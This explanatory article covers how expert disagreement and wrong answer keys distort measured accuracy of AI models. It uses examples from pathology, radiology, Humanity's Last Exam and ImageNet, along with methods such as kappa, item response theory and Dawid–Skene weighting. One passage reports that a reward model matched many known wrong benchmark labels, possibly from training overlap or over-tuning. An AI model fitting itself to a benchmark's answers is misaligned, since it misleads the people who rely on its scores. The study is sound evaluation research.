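# Benchmark answers when experts disagree: how uncertain labels distort the measured accuracy of AI vision and language models

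## How experts supply a benchmark's answers, and why they disagree

A benchmark for an AI system is a fixed set of test items, such as exam questions or medical images, with a recorded answer for each. Developers run a model on the items and report how often its outputs match the answers. In medicine and many other fields, experts supply these answers, and they often disagree about the same item. Suppose five radiologists check a chest X-ray for an enlarged heart. Three see one and two do not, so the benchmark records "disease present". A model that answers "absent" scores zero on that X-ray, although two of the radiologists gave the same answer.

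The recorded answers are called the *ground truth*, or answer key. A *rater* is anyone who supplies a label for an item, and an expert is a rater with training in the task.

### From five readings to one score

Each step from the radiologists' judgments to the answer key loses some information. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) asked each radiologist to rate a finding as present, uncertain but likely, uncertain but unlikely, or absent, then merged the first two ratings into "present" and the last two into "absent". Suppose the five ratings for our X-ray were one "present", two "likely", one "unlikely" and one "absent". After the merger, there are three votes for "present" and two for "absent", and the votes no longer show that only one radiologist was sure of the disease.

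The answer that most raters gave then becomes the *majority label*, and the share of raters who gave it is the *agreement rate*, here 3 out of 5, or 0.6. Most answer keys keep the label and drop the rate, so a three-to-two split looks the same as a unanimous reading. Such close splits can be common. Figures in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) imply that about 72 of the 151 "enlarged heart" labels in one set of 500 X-rays would flip if a single radiologist changed sides. If only one person labelled each item, there is no agreement rate to calculate, and the label is not evidence that a second expert would agree.

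Some benchmarks use *adjudication* instead, where the raters discuss the item until they settle on an answer, or another expert decides. The answer key then lists only the final answer, so it doesn't show that the raters disagreed. Elangovan and colleagues argue against treating that answer as certain, because a different adjudicator might have chosen a different answer. They count the adjudicator's decision as one more opinion, so if two doctors disagree and a third breaks the tie, the agreement rate is 2 out of 3.

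Scoring comes last. The simplest measure is *accuracy*, the share of items on which the model's output matches the key. Accuracy can flatter a model when a disease is rare. If the key lists 20 of 100 X-rays as "present", a model that always answers "absent" has an accuracy of 80% and finds no one who is ill. Researchers therefore report other measures as well:

- *Precision* is the share of the model's "present" answers that match the key.
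- *Recall*, or sensitivity, is the share of the key's "present" items that the model found.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is low if either of them is low.

Say the model flags 25 of the 100 X-rays, and 15 of those are among the 20 that the key lists as "present". Its precision is 15/25, or 0.60, its recall is 15/20, or 0.75, and its F1 is about 0.67. Its accuracy is 85%, because it also matches the key on 70 "absent" X-rays. Now suppose two of five radiologists saw disease on four of the model's ten false alarms. If one more radiologist had voted "present" on each of those four, changing the key's answer to "present", accuracy would rise to 89% and F1 to about 0.78, with no change to the model. If the votes had instead shifted on X-rays where the model matched the key, its scores would have fallen.

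None of these formulas compares the answer key with the patient's actual condition. How closely the two match depends on the *reference standard*, the method used to decide the true answer, such as a biopsy, a later check on how the patient fared, or an expert panel. A biopsy can settle what a radiologist only suspects, but even tissue samples and surgery can be inconclusive. In *The problem with the 'truth'*, Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine endometriosis, in which tissue resembling the lining of the womb grows outside it. Keyhole surgery, with laboratory examination of the tissue, was long the accepted standard. But surgeons cannot see through the wall of an ovary that contains a cyst, and scar tissue can hide deep lesions. Pathologists may receive too little tissue to judge, or tissue with burn damage. Scans show ovarian and deep disease well but often miss superficial disease.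 Recent clinical guidelines no longer name surgery as the gold standard, so anyone who builds an answer key has to choose which kinds of error to accept.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest way to measure how much two experts agree is to count the items they labeled the same. This *raw agreement* can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two readers look at the same 100 scans. Both say yes to 5 and no to 85. They disagree on the other 10, with each reader saying yes to 5 of them.

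| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader A: yes** | 5 | 5 |
| **Reader A: no** | 5 | 85 |

Raw agreement is 90 out of 100, or 0.90. But two readers who each say no to 90 scans will often agree by chance. If each assigned 10 yeses and 90 noes at random, both would say yes 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10) and no 81% of the time (0.90 × 0.90), so chance agreement is 0.82.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) gives the formula as κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Here, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. The lower figure reflects how seldom the two readers agreed on a yes. At least one reader said yes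 to 15 scans, but both said yes to only 5 of them.

Lopsided data also affect kappa. Had the readers agreed on 45 yeses and 45 noes and split evenly on the other 10, raw agreement would still be 0.90 but kappa would be 0.80. A low kappa can thus reflect a rare disease as much as careless readers, and kappas from datasets with different mixes of cases are hard to compare. Researchers also use different verbal labels for the same kappa. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) uses a scale for pairs of raters on which 0.44 is "weak"; on the older Landis and Koch scale it is "moderate". For more than two raters, researchers often use a related measure called Fleiss' kappa. Neither version shows which reader was right, and readers who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

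### Pathologists and the same 240 biopsies

Experienced experts on well-run projects also disagree in this way. The best-known study of such disagreement, *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), recruited 115 pathologists who read breast biopsies in ordinary practice in eight US states. Each read 60 slides from a pool of 240, for a total of 6,900 diagnoses.

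The answer key came from three internationally recognised breast pathologists. They first diagnosed every case independently, and all three agreed on 180 of the 240 (75%). For the other 60, they met, looked at the slides again through a shared microscope and talked until all three accepted one diagnosis. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* describes the procedure in detail.

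The 115 pathologists matched the panel's diagnosis in 75.3% of their readings, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of case. In the table below, atypia means abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it, and ductal carcinoma in situ means abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts.

| Panel's diagnosis | Same diagnosis | More serious | Less serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
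| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

The panel classified one slide as atypia. Of 27 pathologists, 13 agreed, 9 called the tissue benign and 5 diagnosed carcinoma in situ. A woman's treatment could differ a good deal depending on which of these diagnoses she received.

The remaining quarter cannot simply be read as an error rate, and Halasey reported in *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* that pathologists across the United States objected when the study seemed to suggest one. Elmore and colleagues had deliberately included many difficult cases, with atypia making up 30% of the set, against 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice. Participants saw one slide per case and could not order further stains or ask a colleague. Elmore and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no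 evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do.

Still, an unusual panel does not explain the result. In 17 cases, the panel members disagreed at first and then agreed on a diagnosis that differed from the participants' most common one. When the researchers used the participants' choice instead, the overall results barely changed. The panel members' own first readings of the atypia cases matched their final joint diagnosis only 80% of the time.

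Agreement is no better in other specialties. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite a Fleiss' kappa of 0.28 among specialist psychiatrists diagnosing major depression, and an average Cohen's kappa of 0.38 among experts looking for one pattern in recordings of brain activity.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Experts disagree partly because they lack information. A pathologist with one slide, or a radiologist without the patient's history, has to guess at what a fuller file would settle. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians grading chatbot answers for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, disagreed more when context was missing. Unclear instructions have a similar effect. The breast-biopsy participants received no standard definitions of the diagnoses, and nobody told them whether to judge by the look of the cells alone or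 also consider how doctors would treat the patient.

Experts also disagree because they sometimes overlook things. One biopsy in the set was mostly carcinoma in situ with a tiny focus of invasive cancer, and two of the three panel members missed the invasive cancer on first reading. A majority vote would have put the wrong diagnosis into the answer key. The panel caught the mistake when discussing the case, which is a good reason to use adjudication, at least when the evidence is visible on a second look at the slide.

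Often, though, experts disagree about whether an image shows anything abnormal. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked 120 images from each of two public collections. In 40 of the 47 disagreements counted in the paper, one radiologist confirmed the disease on the label while the other saw no finding or could not make it out. The cause could be a mistake, a faint image, or a difference in how much evidence each radiologist wants before naming a disease.

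Better information and instructions do not remove all disagreement among experts. Sylolypavan and colleagues studied 11 intensive-care consultants at one Glasgow hospital who graded the same 60 cases for severity from the same six measurements. Their grades differed even though they were highly experienced and understood the task.

In *Noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Sibony and Sunstein distinguish *bias*, an error that most people make in the same direction, from *noise*, the scatter among judgments that ought to be identical. Their standard example is criminal sentencing. In one study, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of three and a half years. They divide noise into three kinds.

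*Level noise* is a difference in how strict experts are overall. For example, one radiologist reports every slightly large heart, while another reports only clear cases. *Pattern noise* is a difference in how experts respond to particular cases, whatever their overall strictness. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who sends every farmer with chest pain for a heart scan after once missing a serious diagnosis in one. *Occasion noise* is one person's inconsistency from day to day because of tiredness, hurry or mood.

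Occasion noise, the variation in one expert's answers to the same case at different times, can be large. Dlugos and colleagues describe a study in which surgeons judged the same cases at two different times. For 12 of the 19 cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), pathologists read the same 60 breast specimens twice, at least nine months apart. They repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, 84% for carcinoma in situ and only 53% for atypia, according to figures in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*. For atypia, pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnosis about as often as the 115 pathologists agreed with the panel, though the two percentages do not measure quite the same thing.

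A majority vote is useful because pooling several judgments reduces noise. With five raters the reduction is limited, because if three happen to be lenient, the answer key will be lenient too. A vote also doesn't correct bias, since an error that most raters share ends up in the key.

The word "noise" also implies that the judgments should have been identical. That is right for the missed focus of cancer, which would have been a *label error*, a recorded answer that is wrong by the benchmark's intended standard. It is less clear for atypia, because breast tissue runs along a continuum from benign to malignant and pathologists have to draw boundaries on it. Two competent pathologists may place a borderline slide on different sides of a boundary, each with good reasons, which makes their difference *defensible variation*. Some medical questions are open in this way, and more slides or more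 careful readers would not settle them.

People who build and score benchmarks have taken four views of how to handle expert disagreement. The first is that disagreement is a sign that someone made a mistake, which should be found and corrected in the key. The second is that each item has a true answer which the experts' labels reveal only imperfectly, so evaluators should estimate how probable each answer is and include that uncertainty in the score. The third, held by Elangovan and colleagues, among others, is that evaluators should keep the majority label but report results separately for items with high and low agreement rates. The fourth is that an item can have more than one correct answer, and that scoring should take the experts' different answers into account. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) defends this fourth view.

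## The first view: disagreement exposes mistakes, so correct the answer key

Some disagreements arise simply because an expert made a mistake, as when two of the three breast-biopsy panel members at first missed a tiny invasive cancer. People who hold the first view think that many disputed benchmark items are like this. The item has one right answer, somebody recorded a different one, and a more careful check would find the mistake. They therefore treat any disagreement, between two experts or between the key and a strong model, as a reason to recheck the item and, if necessary, change the key.

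The view is most convincing when anyone with the right training can verify the answer without polling other experts. One question in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for language models, concerned a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which moves most of the muscles of the eye. The key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem. But the nerve starts from a cluster of cells in the midbrain, so the right answer was "midbrain", and a model that gave it was marked wrong. Correcting the key also keeps scoring simple, with one answer for each item and one accuracy figure for each model.

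### What a wrong key does to a score

Let *a* be a model's true accuracy, the share of items it answers correctly, and let *e* be the share of items with a wrong key. Assume for now that the model's errors are independent of the key's errors, so the model is just as likely to be right on an item with a wrong key as on any other. Every item falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model is right and whether the key is right.

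| Model's answer | Key | Share of items | Does the model get credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | a(1 − e) | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | ae | No |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − a)(1 − e) | No |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − a)e | Only if the two wrong answers match |

If *r* is the chance that a wrong answer from the model matches a wrong key, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e·r

If a model has a true accuracy of 0.9 and the key has an error rate of 0.1, the first term is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The second term adds nothing when r is 0 and 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, when r is 1, so the measured accuracy is between 0.81 and 0.82, which is 8 to 9 percentage points too low. On a yes-or-no question r is always 1, because there is only one wrong answer. On a question with a free-form answer r should be close to 0, unless the model and the person who wrote the key made the same mistake.

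A perfect model has no wrong answers, so the second term disappears and its score is 1 − e. If one in ten of the key's answers is wrong, a perfect model scores 90%. Any model that scores more than 90% on that benchmark must be matching some of the key's mistakes.

Wrong keys also shrink the measured gaps between models. Rearranged, the formula is e·r + a[1 − e(1 + r)], so the measured gap between two models with the same r is their true gap multiplied by 1 − e(1 + r). If e is 0.1, two models with true accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 would score 0.81 and 0.72 when r is 0, or 0.82 and 0.74 when r is 1, so a ten-point lead becomes nine or eight points. The models stay in the same order as long as r is the same for both and the errors are independent, but Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller showed in 2021 that label errors in real test sets can change the order.

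In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on the gaps between models. They audited items from two benchmarks that ask a model to translate English sentences into formal logic, and judged the reference formula wrong in 117 of 275 FOLIO entries (42.5%) and 42 of 100 MALLS entries. Correcting FOLIO's key widened the gap between the best and worst of three models from 3.4 points (50.9% and 47.5%) to 15.7 points (74.2% and 58.5%).

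Independent errors cannot explain all of this. If the corrected scores are the true ones and r is 0, the formula gives old scores of about 43% for the best model and 34% for the worst. Both models scored higher than that, the worst by a larger margin. The models may have reproduced some of the faulty formulas, or the faults may have tended to affect sentences that the models would have got wrong anyway. Brunello and colleagues also gave the models a corrected list of logical symbols for the second test, so some of the gain may come from better instructions.

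### Three audits of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that several groups have since audited. The most thorough audit is *HLE-Verified* (2026), by Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba. They took all 2,500 public items through two stages.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged each question, its final answer and its worked solution separately. Several strong models also tried each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. Internal reviewers then weighed both kinds of evidence and passed an item only if they had positive reason to think the question and answer were sound. They passed 668 items unchanged.

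The second stage dealt with items that looked faulty but repairable. Two teams of experts independently repaired each one, fixing the question first, then the solution, then the answer, without changing what the item was meant to test. Models generated additional candidate repairs. Internal experts chose one version or combined several, producing 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 went into a separate group labelled "uncertain".

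Zhai and colleagues then tested leading models of early 2026 on both the old and revised versions of the text-only items. The last two columns below cover only items whose question or answer had changed. All figures are percentages.

| Model | All items, old | All items, revised | Changed items, old | Changed items, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
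| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Zhai and colleagues report an average gain of 7 to 10 points over the whole set and 30 to 40 on the changed items. Some of the 1,143 revised items had a fault only in the worked solution, which does not affect scoring, so not all 1,143 answers were wrong. Dividing the overall gains by the gains on changed items suggests that the team altered the question or the answer in about a quarter of the text-only items.

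The jump on the changed items is good evidence that many of the corrections are right. Models from six companies all agreed more with the new answers than with the old ones. They had also stated high confidence in many answers that the old key marked wrong. On the changed items, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. Most of the faulty answers in the old key were incorrect rather than vague or incomplete. In biology and medicine, incorrect answers made up 97% of the answer faults.

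The order of the models did not change, though, and the gap between the top and bottom models narrowed slightly, from 20.5 points to 19.2. Under the simple formula, with a quarter of the keys wrong and r close to 0, correcting them would have widened the gap to about 27 points, so the errors were evidently not spread at random. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on the changed items after correction but only 29% overall, so those items seem to have been relatively easy for this benchmark.

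In 2025, FutureHouse, a research lab that builds AI for science, used experts and AI tools to review the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that about 29% had answers that were misleading or contradicted by published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

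In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) report that 16 of 99 physics questions had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. They had read the questions closely while preparing a study of how models check each other's reasoning. All 99 required several steps of reasoning and a short exact answer, so the rate may not hold for the rest of the physics items. The three audits applied different standards to different subjects, so their percentages cannot be averaged, but each team found faults in roughly a sixth of the items or more.

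### Why hard benchmarks collect errors

The way the benchmark's builders chose questions partly explains why it contains so many mistakes even though specialists wrote it. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors tried each question on several leading models before submitting it, and a question went forward only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that met this condition. Experts reviewed and refined these questions, and the organisers published 2,500 of them. The organisers also offered a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions.

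The filter keeps questions that the models fail, whether the question is hard or its key is wrong. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. The models correctly answer 80% of the 950 questions with correct keys, which leaves 190. They match none of the wrong keys, so all 50 of those questions remain too. The share of wrong keys has risen from 5% to 21% (50 out of 240). An easy question with a wrong key passes the filter as readily as a hard one, which would explain why the corrected items were relatively easy for the weaker models.

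Human experts could have removed these questions when they reviewed them afterwards, but according to The Decoder, they spent only a few minutes on each one and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that each carry one of 1,000 labels. Two teams have relabelled the 50,000 images that researchers use to test models. For ReaL (2020), raters accepted or rejected labels that a group of models had proposed. For ReImageNet (2026), annotators started from scratch and drew a box around every noticeable object. Guo counts an original label as wrong if the ReImageNet annotators did not box the object it names. By that rule, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, compared with 15.7% under a similar rule based on ReaL.

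Guo then kept only the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group had got wrong. ReImageNet showed clearly whether the label was right for 1,833 of them, and 61% of those labels were wrong.

A short formula connects the figures:

share of wrong labels among survivors = π × c / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the share of mislabelled images that survive the filter, and f is the share of all images that survive. With π at 0.111, f at 0.038 and a result of 0.61, c must be about 0.21, so about 21% of the mislabelled images survived all 66 classifiers, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the survivors were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that none of the classifiers could name, which is what the builder of a hard benchmark is looking for.

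Disputed answers are also more common among the questions that models fail. In VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about pictures, ten people answered each question. Guo calls the official answer disputed if fewer than half of them gave it. In a sample of 50,000 questions, 19% had a disputed answer, compared with 66% of the questions that all six tested models failed. A benchmark made of questions that models fail will therefore tend to contain the ones people disagree on most.

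Guo also audited the benchmark ImageNet-Hard. Its builders had kept images that the classifier CLIP could not identify in any of 324 zoomed crops. They removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the rest still had label problems. About half of the benchmark's images come from ImageNet's test set, so Guo could check those against ReImageNet. For 32% of them, none of the benchmark's accepted answers was correct.

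The effect on scores depended on how Guo made the correction. When he added the new labels and kept the old ones, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. He then accepted only objects that were in the picture and left out images that showed none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On this stricter test, the model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, which could be chance. The model gained credit for 26% of its earlier errors but lost credit for 13% of its earlier successes, where it had matched a wrong label by naming an object that was not there. These losses are the r term of the wrong-key formula, and they cancelled nearly all of the gain.

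The model rankings changed little. Guo compared the old and new rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, and found a value of 0.93 under the strict scoring. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

A benchmark made of images that models get wrong can still be useful if people check the images. ImageNet-A also kept images that a model got wrong, but people then picked out the clear pictures of single objects. One annotator, who labelled a sample for Guo without seeing any model's answers, found wrong labels on 10% of the images they could decide, about the same as in ImageNet itself. In another test, Guo took the images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers missed and kept the 444 that both relabelling projects agreed were correctly labelled and showed nothing else. Other models scored 22% before this check and 44% after it, so the checked set was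 still difficult, but because of the pictures rather than labelling problems.

### Finding suspect labels from patterns of answers

Checking every item by hand is slow, so auditors need to know where to look first. Psychologists developed *item response theory* for human exams, to estimate a test-taker's ability and an item's difficulty from the same set of answers. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used it to search for bad labels, with 114 language models as the test-takers. In their version, the chance that a model matches the key on an item is

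P = c + (d − c) × σ(k(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and k sets how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when θ = b. The floor c (not the same as Guo's c) is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and the ceiling d is the chance that a very strong model does.

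On a sound question with four options, a very weak model guesses right about 25% of the time, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty is right 62.5% of the time, and a very strong model is almost always right. On a mislabelled question, measured accuracy can fall as ability rises, because strong models choose the true answer and so match the wrong key less often than weak models that are guessing.

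To find this reversal, Land and Bikel first estimate each model's ability, using only items on which better models tend to do better, so that bad labels don't distort the estimate. They then fit a curve to each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. If the second curve fits the answers better, the item's label is suspect.

They applied the method to nearly 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Excluding items with no single best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspect items were mislabelled. In one, the key favoured a reply on business etiquette in Japan which said that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Of all 874 suspect items, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the other items. A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, was almost as good, with 91.5% of its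 top 200 mislabelled. Evidently, most of the information useful for finding mislabelled items comes from the strong models' disagreement with the key.

Those percentages need some caution because Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 combine the opinions of several strong models instead of having human experts judge all the items. A mistake common to those models could therefore count as a success for the method. A low ceiling can also mean that a question is ambiguous or too hard for even the best model. The method is good for deciding which questions experts should check first, but it does not produce a corrected answer key.

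It can also reveal models that have learned a benchmark's mistakes. Skywork-Reward V2, a model that scores other models' replies, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels that the method detected on preference benchmarks, while comparable models agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers tuned it too closely to them. Such a model has a high r, so a wrong key raises its score relative to other models.

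### Adjudication and external reference standards

Once possible errors have been flagged, someone has to decide the right answers. In the logic audit, two reviewers each checked half of the items and then went over the other's half. In 9.1% of cases, they disagreed about whether the FOLIO formula was correct, and they settled all of these by discussion. They also marked sentences with more than one defensible translation as ambiguous, which an ordinary answer key doesn't allow. These made up 17.8% of FOLIO, and the reviewers reported results with and without them.

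Evidence from outside the item, such as a biopsy, can sometimes settle a question that discussion cannot. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) had to weigh biopsies against experts' visual judgments when they checked six collections of skin images for *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*.

They used the program SelfClean to rank the images by how likely each label was to be wrong. Three experts, one of them a board-certified dermatologist, worked down the list independently. An expert could stop after 58 correct labels in a row. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the chance of such a run would be 0.95^58, or about 5%, so a run that long suggested that few errors remained.

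The number of errors depended heavily on how many experts had to agree. In DDI, a collection of 656 images, at least two of the three experts judged 43 labels wrong, but all three agreed on only 8. In MED-NODE, with 170 images, the figures were 15 and 2. Gröger and colleagues used the unanimous counts, which are less likely to reflect one expert's quirks but may leave real errors in place.

Even then, they did not change the labels. Some of the collections took their diagnoses from laboratory tests on tissue, which provide more information than a photograph. Some melanomas have no dark pigment, so three dermatologists could look at a photograph of one, agree that the "melanoma" label must be a mistake, and all be wrong. Gröger and colleagues argue that a visual check should never overrule a label based on a biopsy or a later consultation. For such items, the experts' disagreement with the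 key shows how hard the photograph is to read.

### Objections to correcting the key

Gröger and colleagues had another reason for leaving the labels alone, and it applies to any audit that relies on a model. SelfClean flags an image when its label doesn't fit the labels of images that the program rates as similar. If experts correct only the flagged images, models that work like SelfClean will gain points, even if every correction is right. Where those models make the same mistake as the answer key, the image isn't flagged, so nobody checks it and the wrong answer still counts as correct.

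In their audit of Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues used language models to solve the questions, propose repairs and review the results. Experts made the final decisions, and the team did not treat agreement among models as proof of an answer. Qwen3-Max, made by their own company, Alibaba, gained 8.2 points, slightly less than the average of 9, so there is no obvious sign that they favoured it. But comparing models with each other cannot rule out a bias that helps all of them.

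Models can also miss errors that a person would catch. Guo asked the recent models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to look for wrong labels in ImageNet-A. In the sample that a human annotator also labelled, the annotator found 14 wrong labels, and the two models jointly identified only one of them. A fairer audit would include a random sample of all the items, with some where the models' answers matched the key.

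Experts can also agree on an error. Every faulty item in Humanity's Last Exam had already passed expert review. The people who corrected the exam were not clearly better qualified than those who wrote it. Zhai and colleagues recruited mostly researchers with master's degrees or doctorates, while the original contributors were mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, writing about their own specialities. When the two groups differ on a narrow question, the later answer is not necessarily better. The argument for the revised key is its procedure, in which two teams worked independently on each repair and a third group reviewed the repairs. Zhai and colleagues have also published the changes, so a specialist who thinks a correction is wrong can check it.

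Respected reference standards can also contradict each other. The two relabellings of ImageNet disagree on whether the original label is right for 14% of the images, which is more than the 11.1% that ReImageNet counts as errors. In medicine, the choice of standard can determine which patients enter the benchmark. Surgeons usually operate for endometriosis only when they have good reason to suspect it, as Deslandes and colleagues point out, so a key based on surgery contains few mild or unexpected cases. If the surgeon burns the tissue away instead of cutting it out, a pathologist has nothing to examine. Pathologists have also found the disease in tissue that looked normal during surgery.

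Deslandes and colleagues suggest combining scans, surgery, tissue samples and symptoms into one label, though they expect the result to be "noisy". They also consider using patients' later progress as the standard, but the symptoms of endometriosis do not track its severity. An auditor cannot determine which of these standards the key should follow by looking more closely at any one patient's scan.

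A well-funded attempt to correct Humanity's Last Exam left 689 items uncertain. The team classed an item as uncertain if settling it would have required unusual assumptions, an outside authority or expertise that the team lacked, or if the experts could not agree. Some of these items could still be repaired, because the second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and faulty questions in engineering or the humanities had little chance of being fixed. Among the items that failed the first stage, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities were uncertain, while in mathematics and biology the reviewers could usually tell whether the answer was right.

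Some questions, however, have no single correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues dropped one about metal fatigue that required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The key used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that used it would lose the point despite sound reasoning. Unless the question is rewritten to state the figure, changing the key to one million would only shift the penalty to models that reasonably used ten million.

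The benchmark's users therefore have to decide whether to keep the 689 items. Dropping them leaves 1,811 questions, an even larger share of them in mathematics and the sciences, where answers are easier to check. If users keep the items, they score models against answers that Zhai and colleagues' specialists could not confirm.

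## The second view: estimate the hidden truth and carry its uncertainty into the score

Users of Humanity's Last Exam could also keep its 689 uncertain items and give each possible answer a probability, instead of treating one unconfirmed answer as correct. People who hold the second view recommend this for any benchmark on which experts disagree. They still assume that each item has one true answer; for example, a patient either has melanoma or does not. They use a statistical model to estimate each answer's probability from the experts' labels.

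The approach is most useful when better evidence is unavailable. A team that labels thousands of skin photographs cannot take a tissue sample from every patient. Even if it could, the specialists who examine the samples agree only moderately in dermatology, according to *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025). A majority vote is a poor substitute because it gives a careful specialist's label the same weight as one from a colleague who often gets such cases wrong.

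Forcing each item into a single label can also favour the wrong models. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* warns of a hidden selection bias towards models that match the forced labels over models that report realistic uncertainty. If five experts split three to two on an item and the key records the majority label, a measure that rewards confidence in that label ranks a model that is 99% sure of it above one that is 60% sure, although 60% is closer to what the votes support.

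### Weighting each rater by their errors

The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. It estimates the hidden true labels and the raters' reliability together, as *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) explains.

Each rater r has an *error table*, whose entry π_r(k, l) is the chance that the rater gives label l when the true answer is k. On a yes-or-no question, the whole table follows from the rater's sensitivity (the chance of answering "present" when the disease is there) and specificity (the chance of answering "absent" when it is not). The table gives more information than overall accuracy does. For example, a radiologist who reports every slightly large heart might have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. Her "present" then multiplies the odds of disease by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, while her "absent" divides them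 by 0.60/0.05, or 12.

If researchers knew the true answers, they could fill in the error tables by counting. If they knew the tables, they could work out the probable answers. They know neither, so they start with a rough guess at the truth, usually each item's vote shares, and alternate between two steps:

1. *Update the tables.* Let q_i(k) be the current probability that item i's true answer is k. The prevalence p_k, the share of items whose true answer is k, is the average of q_i(k) over all items. The entry π_r(k, l) is the sum of q_i(k) over the items that rater r labelled l, divided by the sum of q_i(k) over all the items that rater r labelled.
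2. *Update the answers.* For each item, multiply the prevalence of each answer by the matching entry from every rater's table, so that q_i(k) is proportional to p_k × π_1(k, l_1) × π_2(k, l_2) × …, where l_1 is the first rater's label, l_2 the second's, and so on. Then rescale the results to add up to 1.

They repeat both steps until the numbers stop changing. Statisticians know this procedure as expectation–maximisation.

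Here is one update for an X-ray with three readers. Half of the X-rays show the disease. Reader A is right 95% of the time, whether or not the disease is there, and readers B and C are right 65% of the time. A answers "present", and B and C answer "absent".

| | If the disease is present | If it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance that A answers "present" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
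| Chance that B answers "absent" | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Chance that C answers "absent" | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Product | 0.058 | 0.011 |

The probability of disease is 0.058 / (0.058 + 0.011), or about 0.85, so the weighted answer is "present" even though the majority label is "absent".

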